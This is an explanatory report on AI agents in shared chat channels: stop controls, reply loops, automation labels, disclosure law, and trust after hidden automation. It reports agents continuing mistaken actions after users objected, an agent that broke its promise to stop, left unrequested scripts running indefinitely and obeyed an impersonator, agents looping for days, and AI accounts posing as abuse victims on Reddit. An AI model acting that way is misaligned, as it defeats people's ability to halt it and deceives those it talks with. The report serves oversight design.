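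Requiring two people to approve a command can make oversight more reliable. Anthropic's testers had a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command. At that rate, two independent reviewers would catch it about 25% of the time, which is better but still poor. The benefit disappears if the second person approves because the first one did. Both reviewers should be human, decide without seeing each other's answer, and ideally have different expertise. Requiring two approvals would be tedious for tickets but worthwhile for payments or deleting customer data.

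If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should not go ahead. The Teams Channel Agent goes ahead with meeting summaries after 24 hours without an answer, so it counts someone who is on holiday as having consented.

### Telling an agent to stop, and making it stop

The researcher whose agent was deleting her email told it to stop, but it carried on. This seems to be a common kind of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, examines why people failed to intervene when the agent had relatively little autonomy. In 25 of 42 cases, the agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user objected.

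The model may interpret a "stop" message like any other text. This matters most when the owner of a personal agent is away from the computer it runs on and can reach it only through chat. The gateway should therefore recognise a stop command from an authorised account and end the work itself, without relying on the model to stop.

An agent may not keep its promise to stop. In the seventh case in Agents of Chaos, an agent called Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the public Discord channel, rejecting each remedy Ash offered and demanding a bigger one. Ash deleted names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It announced "I'm done responding" over a dozen times, but replied whenever someone new addressed it.

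Alex spent over an hour getting Ash to make a promise. Shapira and colleagues explain that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. A mute function would have made the promise effective. Chris, the owner, then undid the promise with one message, telling Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash agreed to stay.

Stop controls differ in what they leave running. The table below sets out what each can be expected to do, though products vary.

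| Control | What it stops | What keeps running | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel a task | The current request | Other tasks, timed jobs and programs the agent has already started | The person who asked, and other members if the app allows it |
| Mute in one channel | The agent's posts there | Its work elsewhere, and possibly its reading of that channel | A moderator, or any member if the app allows it |
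| Pause everywhere | New turns in all channels | Programs already running on its machine | The owner, and sometimes an administrator |
| Remove from the channel | Posting there and receiving new messages | The agent itself, its other channels, its timed jobs and what it has already stored | A moderator or administrator |
| End background jobs | Scripts and timed jobs | The chat account, and any jobs on other machines | Someone with access to the machine, usually the owner |
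| Revoke credentials | Access to the services concerned | Programs on its own machine, and access through any credentials that nobody revoked | The owner, or an administrator of each service |

The later steps aren't always more powerful than the earlier ones. For example, removing an agent from a channel may stop less of its activity than pausing it everywhere. If the agent is damaging an outside system, revoking its credentials there should come first, because this works even when nobody can reach the agent's machine. Someone still has to end the agent's background jobs, or they may resume the damage as soon as the agent gets new credentials.

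Slack recommends that developers put pause, resume and stop buttons in App Home, the app's own page in Slack. This gives people one place to find them, but the buttons rely on the developer's program to carry out the request. If that program has frozen or doesn't act on the request, a platform control such as removing the agent's account is more dependable.

Stop controls can also cause harm. In the eighth Agents of Chaos case, Ash accepted a shutdown request from someone impersonating its owner. On another occasion, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

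A pause that people can easily reverse makes such mistakes less harmful. It seems reasonable to let any member cancel a task or mute an agent for an hour, since a malicious member could at most cause a delay. Only the owner or an administrator should be able to erase an agent's memory or revoke its credentials.

### When agents reply to each other

After this false alarm, Shapira and colleagues tried to create a real loop, which became the fourth case in their study. Someone who didn't own the agents told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that language models process. They also designed a protocol for coordinating, and Flux set up a timed job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

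In an earlier attempt, the same case produced jobs that nobody had asked to be permanent. The researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to check it. Ash started two scripts that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed several problems, including that the processes would be hard to kill later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version. (Ash didn't always do this. When someone asked it to watch for changed files until nothing changed, it finished after about three minutes.)

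The nine-day conversation averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour, so a sudden rise in cost would not have revealed the loop. Other loops can grow very quickly.

Suppose a channel has four agents, and each replies to every message from another agent. One agent posts a message and the other three reply. Each of those replies draws three more, which makes nine, and the next round has 27. The tenth round alone would contain 59,049 messages.

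Let *R* be the average number of replies that each message draws from agents. One message then leads to an expected total, including itself, of

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + ...

If *R* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *R*). The total is 2 messages when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, as in the channel of four agents, the conversation grows until something interrupts it. Ash and Flux had an *R* of 1, because each message drew exactly one reply. Their conversation didn't grow, but nothing in that pattern would make it end.

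Mention gating lowers *R*. If each message has a 10% chance of naming each of the other three agents, *R* is 0.3, and one message leads to about 1.4 messages in total. But if each agent names the one it is answering, *R* returns to 1. OpenClaw has a similar weakness if an owner lets it accept messages from other agents, because on most platforms it treats a reply to one of its own messages as a mention. A safer rule is to ignore mentions by other agents unless a person has approved that exchange. The old IRC rule that no program may automatically answer a notice similarly sets *R* to zero for those messages.

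A turn limit lets the conversation start normally but sets *R* to zero after a fixed number of replies. If each of the four agents can reply five times between human messages, they can post at most 20 replies before they have to wait for a person. Only a person's message should reset the count. If a timed job could reset it, Flux's regular check for messages would have kept the exchange going.

A rate limit slows a loop but may not end it. Suppose each of the four agents can post six times an hour and discards any further replies. Together they post 24 messages an hour, which would draw 72 replies without the limit but only 24 with it. The limit therefore reduces *R* from 3 to 1, and the agents can keep posting 576 messages a day. Slack recommends rate limits to guard against runaway costs, and they also give people time to notice a loop. A channel also needs a turn limit, or a total budget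 that only a person can renew.

### Which controls could be compulsory

Developers can leave out any of these controls unless a platform or a law requires them. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating the interface directly. They note that laws already require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails and controls for consenting to the use of personal data. Requiring a button can also force developers to change the underlying system so that the button works.

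They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over its task
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise sensitive work
- rules that users set, including when the agent must ask for approval
- memory that users can inspect and edit
- for agents with deep access to a computer, a display of whether the sandbox that confines them is still secure.

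Feng and colleagues recommend first requiring the features that companies have the least commercial reason to provide. For example, many agents already show their reasoning because customers like it, but few report on the state of their sandbox. The proposal is based on existing designs, and the paper doesn't test whether compulsory features would prevent harm.

The six features serve the agent's user. Companies probably have the least commercial incentive to build features for everyone else in a channel. A company has good reason to give Priya a cancel button, since she may be paying for the agent, but less reason to give Ines a way to mute it. It also has less reason to provide a list of background jobs, which mostly reveals problems. A temporary mute for members, a complete list of jobs and a stop command that works without the model would therefore be good candidates for a legal requirement.

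Regulators could also test these controls fairly easily. An evaluator could ask an agent to start a task, a script and a timed job, then press stop and check a minute later what was still running. The rule would have to cover actions under way. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent might halt immediately, finish the current step or undo its recent work. An immediate halt is right for an agent that is deleting email one message at a time, but halting partway through a database transfer could leave the database in a worse state than before.

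Compulsory approval is harder to justify as a general rule. A law can require a prompt but can't ensure that anyone reads it. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about watch mode, comparing its users to drivers who keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention. If the law required approval for every action, people would probably become less careful, and companies could blame whoever clicked the button. It would be more useful to require approval only for a short list of irreversible actions, with a preview of the consequences and no action if nobody responds.

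Many agents in channels belong to individuals who run open-source software at home, and regulators could hardly inspect them all. Requiring Slack or Discord to provide a mute button for every app account would be more practical. But this wouldn't cover an agent that runs on its owner's personal WhatsApp account, because the platform has not marked that account as software.

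## Labelling automated accounts, replies and actions

A compulsory mute button for app accounts works only if the platform knows which accounts are software. People in the channel learn this from an automation label, a visible mark that an account, message or action is automated.

Suppose Priya asks an agent in Slack to open a ticket for the failed build. A label beside the agent's name would cover the whole account. A line under one reply could identify that text as written by a language model. A note on the ticket, in another company's system, could record that the agent created it for Priya. Ravi, who receives the ticket and never saw the thread, would learn of the agent's role only from that note.

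The platform is best placed to label automated accounts because it can identify which accounts connect through its official API. It can't identify which words in a message came from a model, so the developer has to mark those. When an agent acts in another service, the developer's program has to write the label into that service's record of the action, if the record has room for one. Users can also label their own messages by hand, if they remember and are willing.

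### What five platforms require

Slack, Discord, Telegram, Reddit and X all have a label for automated accounts. Slack's *Developing an agent* says the "agent" label depends on a permission that the developer requests. Telegram's *Bots* describes a "bot" label that appears where a person's online status would be. Twentysix26's *What is a bot account?*, an undated third-party guide, describes a "Bot" tag next to the account's name on Discord. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) covers Reddit's new labels, and X sets out its requirements in its developer rules.

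| Platform | Label on the account | Who switches it on | Software that uses a person's own account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack | "Agent" | Slack, once the app has the permission | Slack's guide asks for an "on behalf of" label |
| Discord | "Bot" | Discord | Forbidden |
| Telegram | "bot" | Telegram | Allowed for business users in private chats |
| Reddit | "Developer Platform App" or "App" | Reddit, after the developer registers or Reddit detects automation | Reddit encourages a separate account |
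| X | "Automated" | The developer, in the app's settings | Allowed through the official interface, with the label |

X relies on developers to label their own automated accounts, so the label identifies only accounts whose developers cooperate. X also requires the account's bio to state that it is a bot and who operates it. The account must link to one that a person manages, which gives people someone to contact with complaints. Developers need X's approval before launching AI-generated replies, and even approved bots can't impersonate a human.

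On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced two labels for automated accounts, one for apps built with Reddit's own tools and one for other automated accounts. Reports differ on where the labels appear. According to Help Net Security, Reddit moved them from an app's content to its profile on 31 March, whereas Social Media Today describes them as part of the username. The placement matters because someone reading a long thread may never open a profile.

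Telegram's label now identifies bots more reliably than their usernames do. The rule that a bot's username must end in "bot" has exceptions, including @gif, @wiki and @bing, and anyone can give a bot a collectible username without the ending. Telegram also lets people mention some agents in groups those agents haven't joined, so an administrator can't rely on the member list to see which agents are taking part.

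An agent can also appear under two identities. Gumloop's *Why Doesn't My Custom Slack App Identity Appear on Triggered Messages?* explains that an agent built with Gumloop uses its own name and logo when someone mentions it in Slack, but posts as a generic Gumloop bot when an automated trigger starts it. Members can see that both identities are software, but someone who mutes one might be surprised to get messages from the other.

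Most of Slack's guidance on labels isn't binding, but its *Developer policy* bars developers from changing an app's appearance or disclosures after Slack has reviewed it, unless they submit it again. Removing a clear AI disclosure from a reviewed app therefore requires a new submission.

### When an account has no label

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said of the new label that "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". Readers will probably also assume that an unlabelled account is a person. The more agents carry the label, the safer that assumption is.

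Suppose that agents write 300 of the 1,000 messages in a community. If 90% of those are labelled, 30 of the 730 unlabelled messages come from agents, so a reader who assumes that unlabelled messages come from people is wrong about 4% of the time. If only half are labelled, the reader is wrong about 18% of the time. Agents that avoid labels are also likely to be the ones with something to hide.

Reddit therefore plans to check accounts that look automated. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes the options. The lightest is a passkey, which needs a physical action such as touching a phone's sensor. This makes it likely that a person was present, but they could hand the account back to an agent right afterwards. A passkey also can't show whether the same person is behind several accounts. Biometric services such as World ID can, and Huffman prefers them to government identity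 documents, which Reddit would use only where the law requires them.

Some Reddit users worried that its checks would wrongly flag people as automated. One said she had lost her Instagram account that way, and that sending videos of herself hadn't restored it. Reddit also plans to treat users' accusations as evidence, so a group could try to force checks on someone whose opinions it dislikes. Reddit says the checks will be rare.

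### Names, avatars and "on behalf of"

Slack tells developers that users should never have to question whether they are dealing with a person or software. It recommends a clearly non-human avatar and a name based on the agent's function, such as "Recruit Assistant" or "Deal Desk", because a human first name can make this unclear.

People can't always tell from a functional name that an account is automated, though. Some companies have a deal desk staffed by people, and "Recruit Assistant" could be a junior employee's job title. Slack's guide also uses agents called Devin and Claude, both people's names, as examples of good practice.

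The advice on descriptions has a similar problem. Slack prefers "Creates issues from Slack threads" to "An AI-powered project management assistant" because the first states what the agent does, but only the second mentions AI. "AI agent that creates issues from Slack threads" would do both.

When an agent uses someone's identity to act, Slack recommends the words "on behalf of [user]", so that recipients know a person authorised the action and an agent performed it. This works well if Priya asks for a ticket and the agent creates it. But if the agent also raises the priority of another ticket because it seems related, "on behalf of Priya" would suggest that she authorised a change she doesn't know about.

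The label also doesn't show when the request was made. A weekly report that Priya set up in March still goes out on her behalf in October, perhaps after she has changed teams. "Posted by Build Agent from a weekly job that Priya set up in March" is longer, but the reader can see that nobody asked for this particular message today. If Tom changed Priya's original request in the thread, the label should name him too.

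Slack recommends a further label for content that an agent created and the user hasn't reviewed. In its example, an agent called Tiny made a canvas (Slack's shared document) for someone, and a line at the top marks it as AI-generated and not yet reviewed. This is one of the more useful labels because readers can tell from it how much care to take.

Slack's guide doesn't define a review. If the mark disappears when Priya opens the canvas, that only shows she opened it. A button she has to press would be better, and pressing it could change the mark to "Priya reviewed this at 14:10". The original mark should return if the agent edits the text afterwards.

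Slack advises ending an app's messages with a disclaimer that a language model generated them. One of its samples reads, "This tool uses AI to generate responses, so some information may be inaccurate." If the disclaimer is the same under every message, it doesn't help readers judge which answers to doubt. But it stays with the message in places where the account's label might not appear.

### How a label gets lost

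People see an account label because the app draws it next to the name. When the words go somewhere else, the label may stay behind. Apps differ in the details, but this is roughly what to expect:

| What happens | The account's label | A label in the message text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone forwards the message | Survives if the app shows the original sender and marks that account as software | Survives if the app forwards the whole text |
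| Someone copies or quotes a sentence | Disappears | Disappears unless the quotation includes it |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Survives if the name and tag are in the picture | Survives if that part of the message is in the picture |
| A phone shows a notification | May disappear, leaving the name and the first few words | Disappears if it comes at the end of a long message |
| A bridge copies the message to another platform | The bridge's own label may replace it | Survives if the bridge copies the whole text |

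A bridge is a program that links channels on different platforms, such as Telegram and Discord. If the bridge posts on Discord through its own bot account, every message from Telegram arrives with the "Bot" tag, including those that people wrote. Discord's members would soon learn to ignore the tag on bridged messages, and would have no way to tell which ones came from an agent. The bridge could solve this by adding a word such as "[agent]" to the text of only the agents' messages.

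A short label at the start of a message avoids most of these losses. But everyone has to read it every time, which is tiresome in a channel where an agent posts fifty updates a day. It may be worth reserving the label for messages that people are likely to pass on, such as an outage announcement or a summary of a decision.

Sometimes a message has no visible label even though the platform has data showing that a bot sent it. Telegram's business users can connect a bot that answers private messages from their own account. According to Telegram's *Connected business bots*, the data for each message the bot sends includes a flag and the bot's identifier. But grammY's *Telegram Business*, documentation for a popular toolkit for building bots, says the customer can't tell whether the person or the bot sent the message. The account's owner, who already knows about the bot, sees a small indicator.

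Other agents depend on these labels too. If an agent posts through a person's account, its messages could reset a turn limit and keep a loop going. The platform therefore has to include the label in the data it sends to software, as well as show it on the screen.

### Whether people notice and understand

Readers may not notice a label even when a rule requires one. A small grey tag beside a name is easy to overlook in a fast conversation, and Slack, Telegram and X give no figures on how many readers notice their labels in the documents that describe them.

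A useful experiment would test what people understand from a label as well as whether they notice it. Researchers could have people take part in a busy channel, then ask them which participants were software and whether a person had read a particular message before it was sent. Many people might get the second question wrong even if they had seen the tag. The label's wording probably matters here. Reddit would give the same "App" label to a script that posts football scores and an agent that argues about politics, and readers can't tell from "App" or "Bot" whether the account writes its own sentences.

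### Three cases that don't fit the labels

Dana runs an OpenClaw agent on her own WhatsApp account, so its replies in her "Site team" group appear under her name. Tom asks a chatbot to draft an answer about the build, glances at it and presses send. A shopkeeper and an agent take turns answering customers from one account. The rules of the five platforms would treat these three arrangements very differently:

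| | An agent posts through a person's account | A person sends an AI draft after a glance | A person and an agent share an account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack's guide | Label it "on behalf of" the person | No "unreviewed" mark if a glance counts as a review | Readers must be able to tell the agent from the person at all times |
| Discord | Forbidden | The ban on automated accounts doesn't apply, because a person sends the message | The agent needs its own bot account |
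| Telegram | Allowed in private chats through a business connection, with no label the customer can see | No bot sends the message, so it has no label | Allowed in the same way as the first case |
| Reddit | An "App" label, or a check that a person is behind the account | Allowed, unless the community forbids it | Separate accounts encouraged, because the label covers everything |
| X | An "Automated" label, and no control through a web browser | Probably no label, since the rule covers automated accounts | The label covers the person's posts too |

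Dana's case is the clearest because Discord bans automating a personal account. It calls such accounts "self-bots" and may terminate them, since it offers separate bot accounts for automation. Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024) also forbids applications from asking users for their login tokens, which an agent would normally need to take over a person's account. The ban lets other users expect that a person is running each personal account, but Discord has to detect violations, and an agent that posts a few times a day at plausible hours could be hard to spot.

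Slack objects to agents that pose as people partly because they complicate auditing. If Dana's agent uses her account to tell a client that the launch is on Friday, the chat history attributes the message to Dana. She may still have good reasons to let the agent use her account, since her colleagues already have her number. A prefix such as "Dana's agent:" on each reply would show them who wrote it without a second account, as long as the gateway, rather than the model, adds the prefix.

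Tom's case is the hardest because the need for a label depends on what readers want to know. No label is needed to show who decided to send the message, since that was Tom, but one would be needed to show that a model wrote it. Readers may care more about whether Tom checked that the certificate had expired, which neither kind of label would show.

Reddit has chosen to label automated accounts but not AI-written text. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports that using AI to write a post doesn't break Reddit's policies, though moderators can set their own rules. Huffman called such writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". A practical argument for this approach is that people use AI to correct spelling, translate, shorten and compose, so a rule covering all of these would label a large share of messages. Someone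 writing in a second language would have to label almost every message.

The argument for labelling is that colleagues rely on Tom's message because they think he knows about the build. If he accepted a plausible draft in two seconds, they are relying on a model without knowing it. A team could ask for a label only when the model supplied the facts, and not when it tidied Tom's own explanation. But only Tom would know which had happened, so the rule would depend on his honesty.

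In the shopkeeper's case, the label has to change from one message to the next. Chat Data's *Telegram Business Account Support* advertises a product of this kind with the words "AI replies as you, not as a bot". When the owner types a reply, the AI stops answering that customer for 30 minutes by default. A customer who correctly concludes at 10:00 that the shopkeeper is replying in person could be talking to software at 10:31, under the same name and picture.

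An account label can't accurately describe an account that a shopkeeper shares with an agent. Suppose the account sends 100 messages a week and the agent writes 40 of them. Labelling the account as automated would make the shopkeeper's 60 messages appear to come from software, while leaving it unlabelled would make the agent's 40 appear to come from the shopkeeper. Labelling each message would attribute all 100 correctly, and Telegram already stores the flag this requires.

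PPC Land describes a similar problem for Reddit's moderators. Reddit could label a moderator's whole account as an app because it uses a script for repetitive jobs, even if the moderator writes every comment personally. Huffman acknowledged this was a grey area. The moderator could move the script to a second account, as Reddit encourages, but would then have to give that account moderating powers and keep it secure.

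### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI agents so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with AI. An agent's provider is broadly the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It is not required where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in that context. The 2024 text applies these rules from 2 August 2026, but that date may have been amended since, so it is worth checking against the Act's current wording.

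In a private work channel, the exception will often apply. If an engineering team installed an agent, gave it a robot avatar and mentions it every day, the team's members know that it is an AI. A contractor who joins on Monday may not know this, and will first interact with the agent later than everyone else. The Act's requirements are less clear for Ines, who reads the agent's messages but never addresses it, because the duty concerns direct interaction.

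New people constantly join public communities, and it wouldn't be obvious to them that an agent with a human name and photograph is automated. A platform's label might be enough if people can see it clearly when they first talk to the agent. Article 50 still applies to free and open-source systems, which the Act exempts from many other requirements. But if a hobbyist combines open-source software with a model they choose, it is debatable who the provider is.

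Article 50 also covers some text that nobody interacts with. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule wouldn't apply to Tom's note about a build in the work channel, because he isn't informing the public. If his message were a public statement about contaminated water, whether his two-second glance was an adequate review would be a legal question.

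California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law covers public-facing websites and apps. It doesn't cover an agent that repairs builds in a private channel, because the channel isn't public-facing and the agent isn't trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

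The law also leaves out much automated activity in public communities. It covers a bot that poses as a happy customer to sell headphones, but generally not one that poses as an ordinary member to make a quiet server look lively. Discord's policy does forbid automated messages for that purpose. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or almost all, automated. The shopkeeper's account, where a person wrote 60 of the 100 messages, wouldn't qualify even if the agent's 40 were sales talk. The law also places no duty on platforms.

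China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Services that generate text for the public must in many cases add a visible label to it, and must put a hidden label in the data of files they produce. People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label.

These rules probably wouldn't apply to an agent that a company runs only for its own staff, because they build on earlier regulations for services offered to the public. In a public community, they would be stricter than the EU's rules in Tom's case. He would have to declare that AI had generated his message, even if he had read it carefully first.

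## What hidden automation does to trust

Hidden automation is automated participation that nobody discloses to the other members. In a mild case, a member sends a model's draft under their own name, and their colleagues may never find out. In more serious cases, an agent posts through a person's account or under the name of someone who doesn't exist. The effect on trust depends on whether members notice at the time and on what happens if they find out later.

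### Whether members can tell

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports the test closest to a group channel. In November 2026, 221 students at a US university each joined one of nine online discussions about Thanksgiving. Three threads had only human participants, three included generic agents, and three included agents with personas built from the writing styles of real Reddit users. In the six threads with agents, the software gave an agent a chance to reply after every two human comments. Everyone posted under an invented display name, and no label marked the agents. However, all the students, including those in the human-only threads, had received a consent form stating that AI agents might take part.

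Participants then answered a questionnaire on whether they believed anyone in their discussion was an AI. In threads with generic agents, 66% said yes, compared with 64% in threads with persona agents. But so did 61% in threads with no agents.

The students judged correctly about 65% of the time when agents were present and 39% of the time when they weren't, for an average of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A student's suspicion was therefore almost no evidence that an agent was present. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a discussion includes an agent should raise that estimate to only about 11% after becoming suspicious.

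The students had little evidence to judge from, since their comments averaged about 24 words and the topic was undemanding. They also only had to say whether any agent was present, so their answers don't measure how well people could identify a particular account as an agent. Colleagues who have worked together for years might do better, because they know each other's writing and can ask in person.

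People can do badly even when detection is their only task. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants had five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time, then chose which one was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to adopt a humanlike persona, so they were right 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such persona, 21% of the time. Agents whose owners want to hide them, which matter more, may therefore be much harder to spot than agents that aren't trying to pass as human.

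### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, they award it a "delta". The community forbids undisclosed AI comments, but researchers at the University of Zurich posted them from November 2024 to March 2025.

Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

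1. A model filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the models saw only the post. In the "personalization" condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
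3. The models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and never less than 10. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

In some of these comments, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts and found that 43% included a claim to some personal identity and 65% included an appeal to personal experience. A language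 model classified the comments, although the researchers checked 100 of its identity decisions and found no systematic errors.

The Zurich team reported that 18.0% of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 16.8% of generic comments, 9.0% of community-aligned comments and 2.7% of comments by human members. They concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The size of this advantage is open to doubt. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because they left out posts that later disappeared. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the results, and it's unclear from the abstract whether the human baseline had the same exclusions. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* also criticises the study for not accounting for other bots, trolls or the way the delta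 system works. Profiling the posters made little difference, since the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is far smaller than the margin of error. The team inferred strangers' ethnicity and politics without their consent, for no clear gain in persuasion.

According to the abstract, members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is consistent with the evidence that people are bad at spotting agents, but members may have had suspicions they didn't voice. Most students in the Thanksgiving study said they suspected AI when given a questionnaire, but r/changemyview's members weren't given one.

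The members learned about the experiment because the researchers revealed it. After collecting their data, the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, which they called "part of a disclosure step" (Ho, Washington Post, 2025). The moderators told the community on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule on AI comments, but argued that telling members would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify it.

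Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators described the experiment as "psychological manipulation". One moderator told Retraction Watch that the community was happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first, but that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing data. The announcement drew around 1,500 comments, and trust was a recurring theme. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the community's future and asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?"

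The university's position changed over the following days. It initially told the moderators that it had formally warned the study's leader, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) then reported that an ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The researchers' abstract describes the study simply as approved, but Pursuit reports that they never sought approval for switching from values-based arguments to personalised ones.

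The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. The researchers decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending formal legal demands to the university and the team.

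The case is strong evidence that people can get very angry when they discover hidden automation, but much weaker evidence of how far trust fell, because nobody measured trust before and after. Even if each of the 1,500 comments came from a different person, the commenters would make up about 0.04% of the membership, and upset members were probably more likely to comment. Members also learned at the same time that software had written the comments, that the life stories were false, that a model had profiled them, and that they had been part of an experiment. An agent with an invented history of abuse might have caused much of the same anger even if it had been labelled.

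The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had also used false identities outside persuasion experiments, in dealings with a software maintainer.

### Disclosing, hiding and getting caught

Owners can immediately reduce people's trust in their agent by disclosing that it wrote something, but hiding this risks a larger loss of trust later.

The main evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 experiments. People consistently trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who didn't mention it. This held for roles including professors, analysts and investment funds, for several wordings of the disclosure, and for both voluntary and compulsory disclosure. The last experiment also found that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did.

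These experiments concern trust in someone who used AI for a task, so they fit Tom's situation more closely than that of an agent with its own account. They probably also understate how it feels to be deceived by a colleague, because reading that a stranger concealed something is very different from learning that you have spent three months asking an agent for advice, thinking it was a person.

Two earlier studies explain why concealment is tempting. In one, *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), participants repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, that their partner was a human or a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only if people didn't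 know they were bots. Participants who knew remained biased against the bots even after the bots had cooperated for some time.

The second study looked at AI-suggested replies, the short responses that a messaging app offers for a person to send. In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues found that using these replies led conversation partners to see each other as closer and more cooperative. But people thought less of a partner whom they suspected of using them. Someone who writes in a stilted way could therefore be judged more harshly without having used AI at all.

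A more recent experiment suggests that disclosure doesn't always make a message less effective. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other doubtful belief they held. The arguments reduced belief whether or not people recognised their source as AI. This doesn't contradict Schilke and Reimann, because someone can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever made it. A label may do little harm to an agent that explains why a build failed and links to the log, but it is a bigger risk for an agent that asks people to take its word for something.

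Few studies compare the three groups needed to settle the dilemma: people who know about the automation from the start, people who never find out, and people who find out later.

| Study | Disclosed from the start | Hidden throughout | Hidden, then exposed | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schilke and Reimann | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the last experiment | Trust in someone who used AI |
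| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Cooperation in a game |
| The Zurich experiment | No | Yes, until the researchers revealed it | Yes, but with no comparison group | Persuasion before the exposure |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Everyone knew that agents might be present | No | No | Participation, range of ideas and ratings of the discussion |

None of these studies follows an agent through weeks of ordinary work in a channel and then measures how members react when they find out. This matters because the risk of exposure grows over time. Suppose an owner loses 1 unit of trust by disclosing the agent and 3 if it is exposed. Hiding the agent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. If each message has a 1% chance of revealing the agent, the total chance passes one in three at the 41st message. A busy agent could post that many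 in a week. These numbers are invented, but concealment that looks sensible in a single conversation can easily lose more trust than disclosure would in a permanent channel.

An agent can be exposed without a member noticing anything odd, so the chance of exposure per message isn't necessarily far below 1%, even if members are very bad at detecting agents. The Zurich accounts lasted four months before their operators revealed them. In a company, an administrator might find the agent in a list of connected apps, or the owner might mention it to a colleague. The calculation also includes only the trust that the owner loses, although exposure would harm the other members too.

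### One message, one colleague, the whole channel

Priya might lose trust in Tom's message about the expired certificate, in Tom himself, or in everything she reads in the channel.

*PeerPen* (2026) reports all of these concerns in interviews about a tool that helps volunteers write replies in online mental health communities. One participant would take a comment less seriously if they knew AI had generated it. Another would be upset with whoever sent it, and called having AI write a comment addressed to them a "violation of trust". Participants also worried about what would happen to a community if many people used such a tool. However, they were reacting to an imagined discovery. People seeking mental health support also particularly want another person's attention, while someone who needs to know why a build failed may care much more about whether the answer is right.

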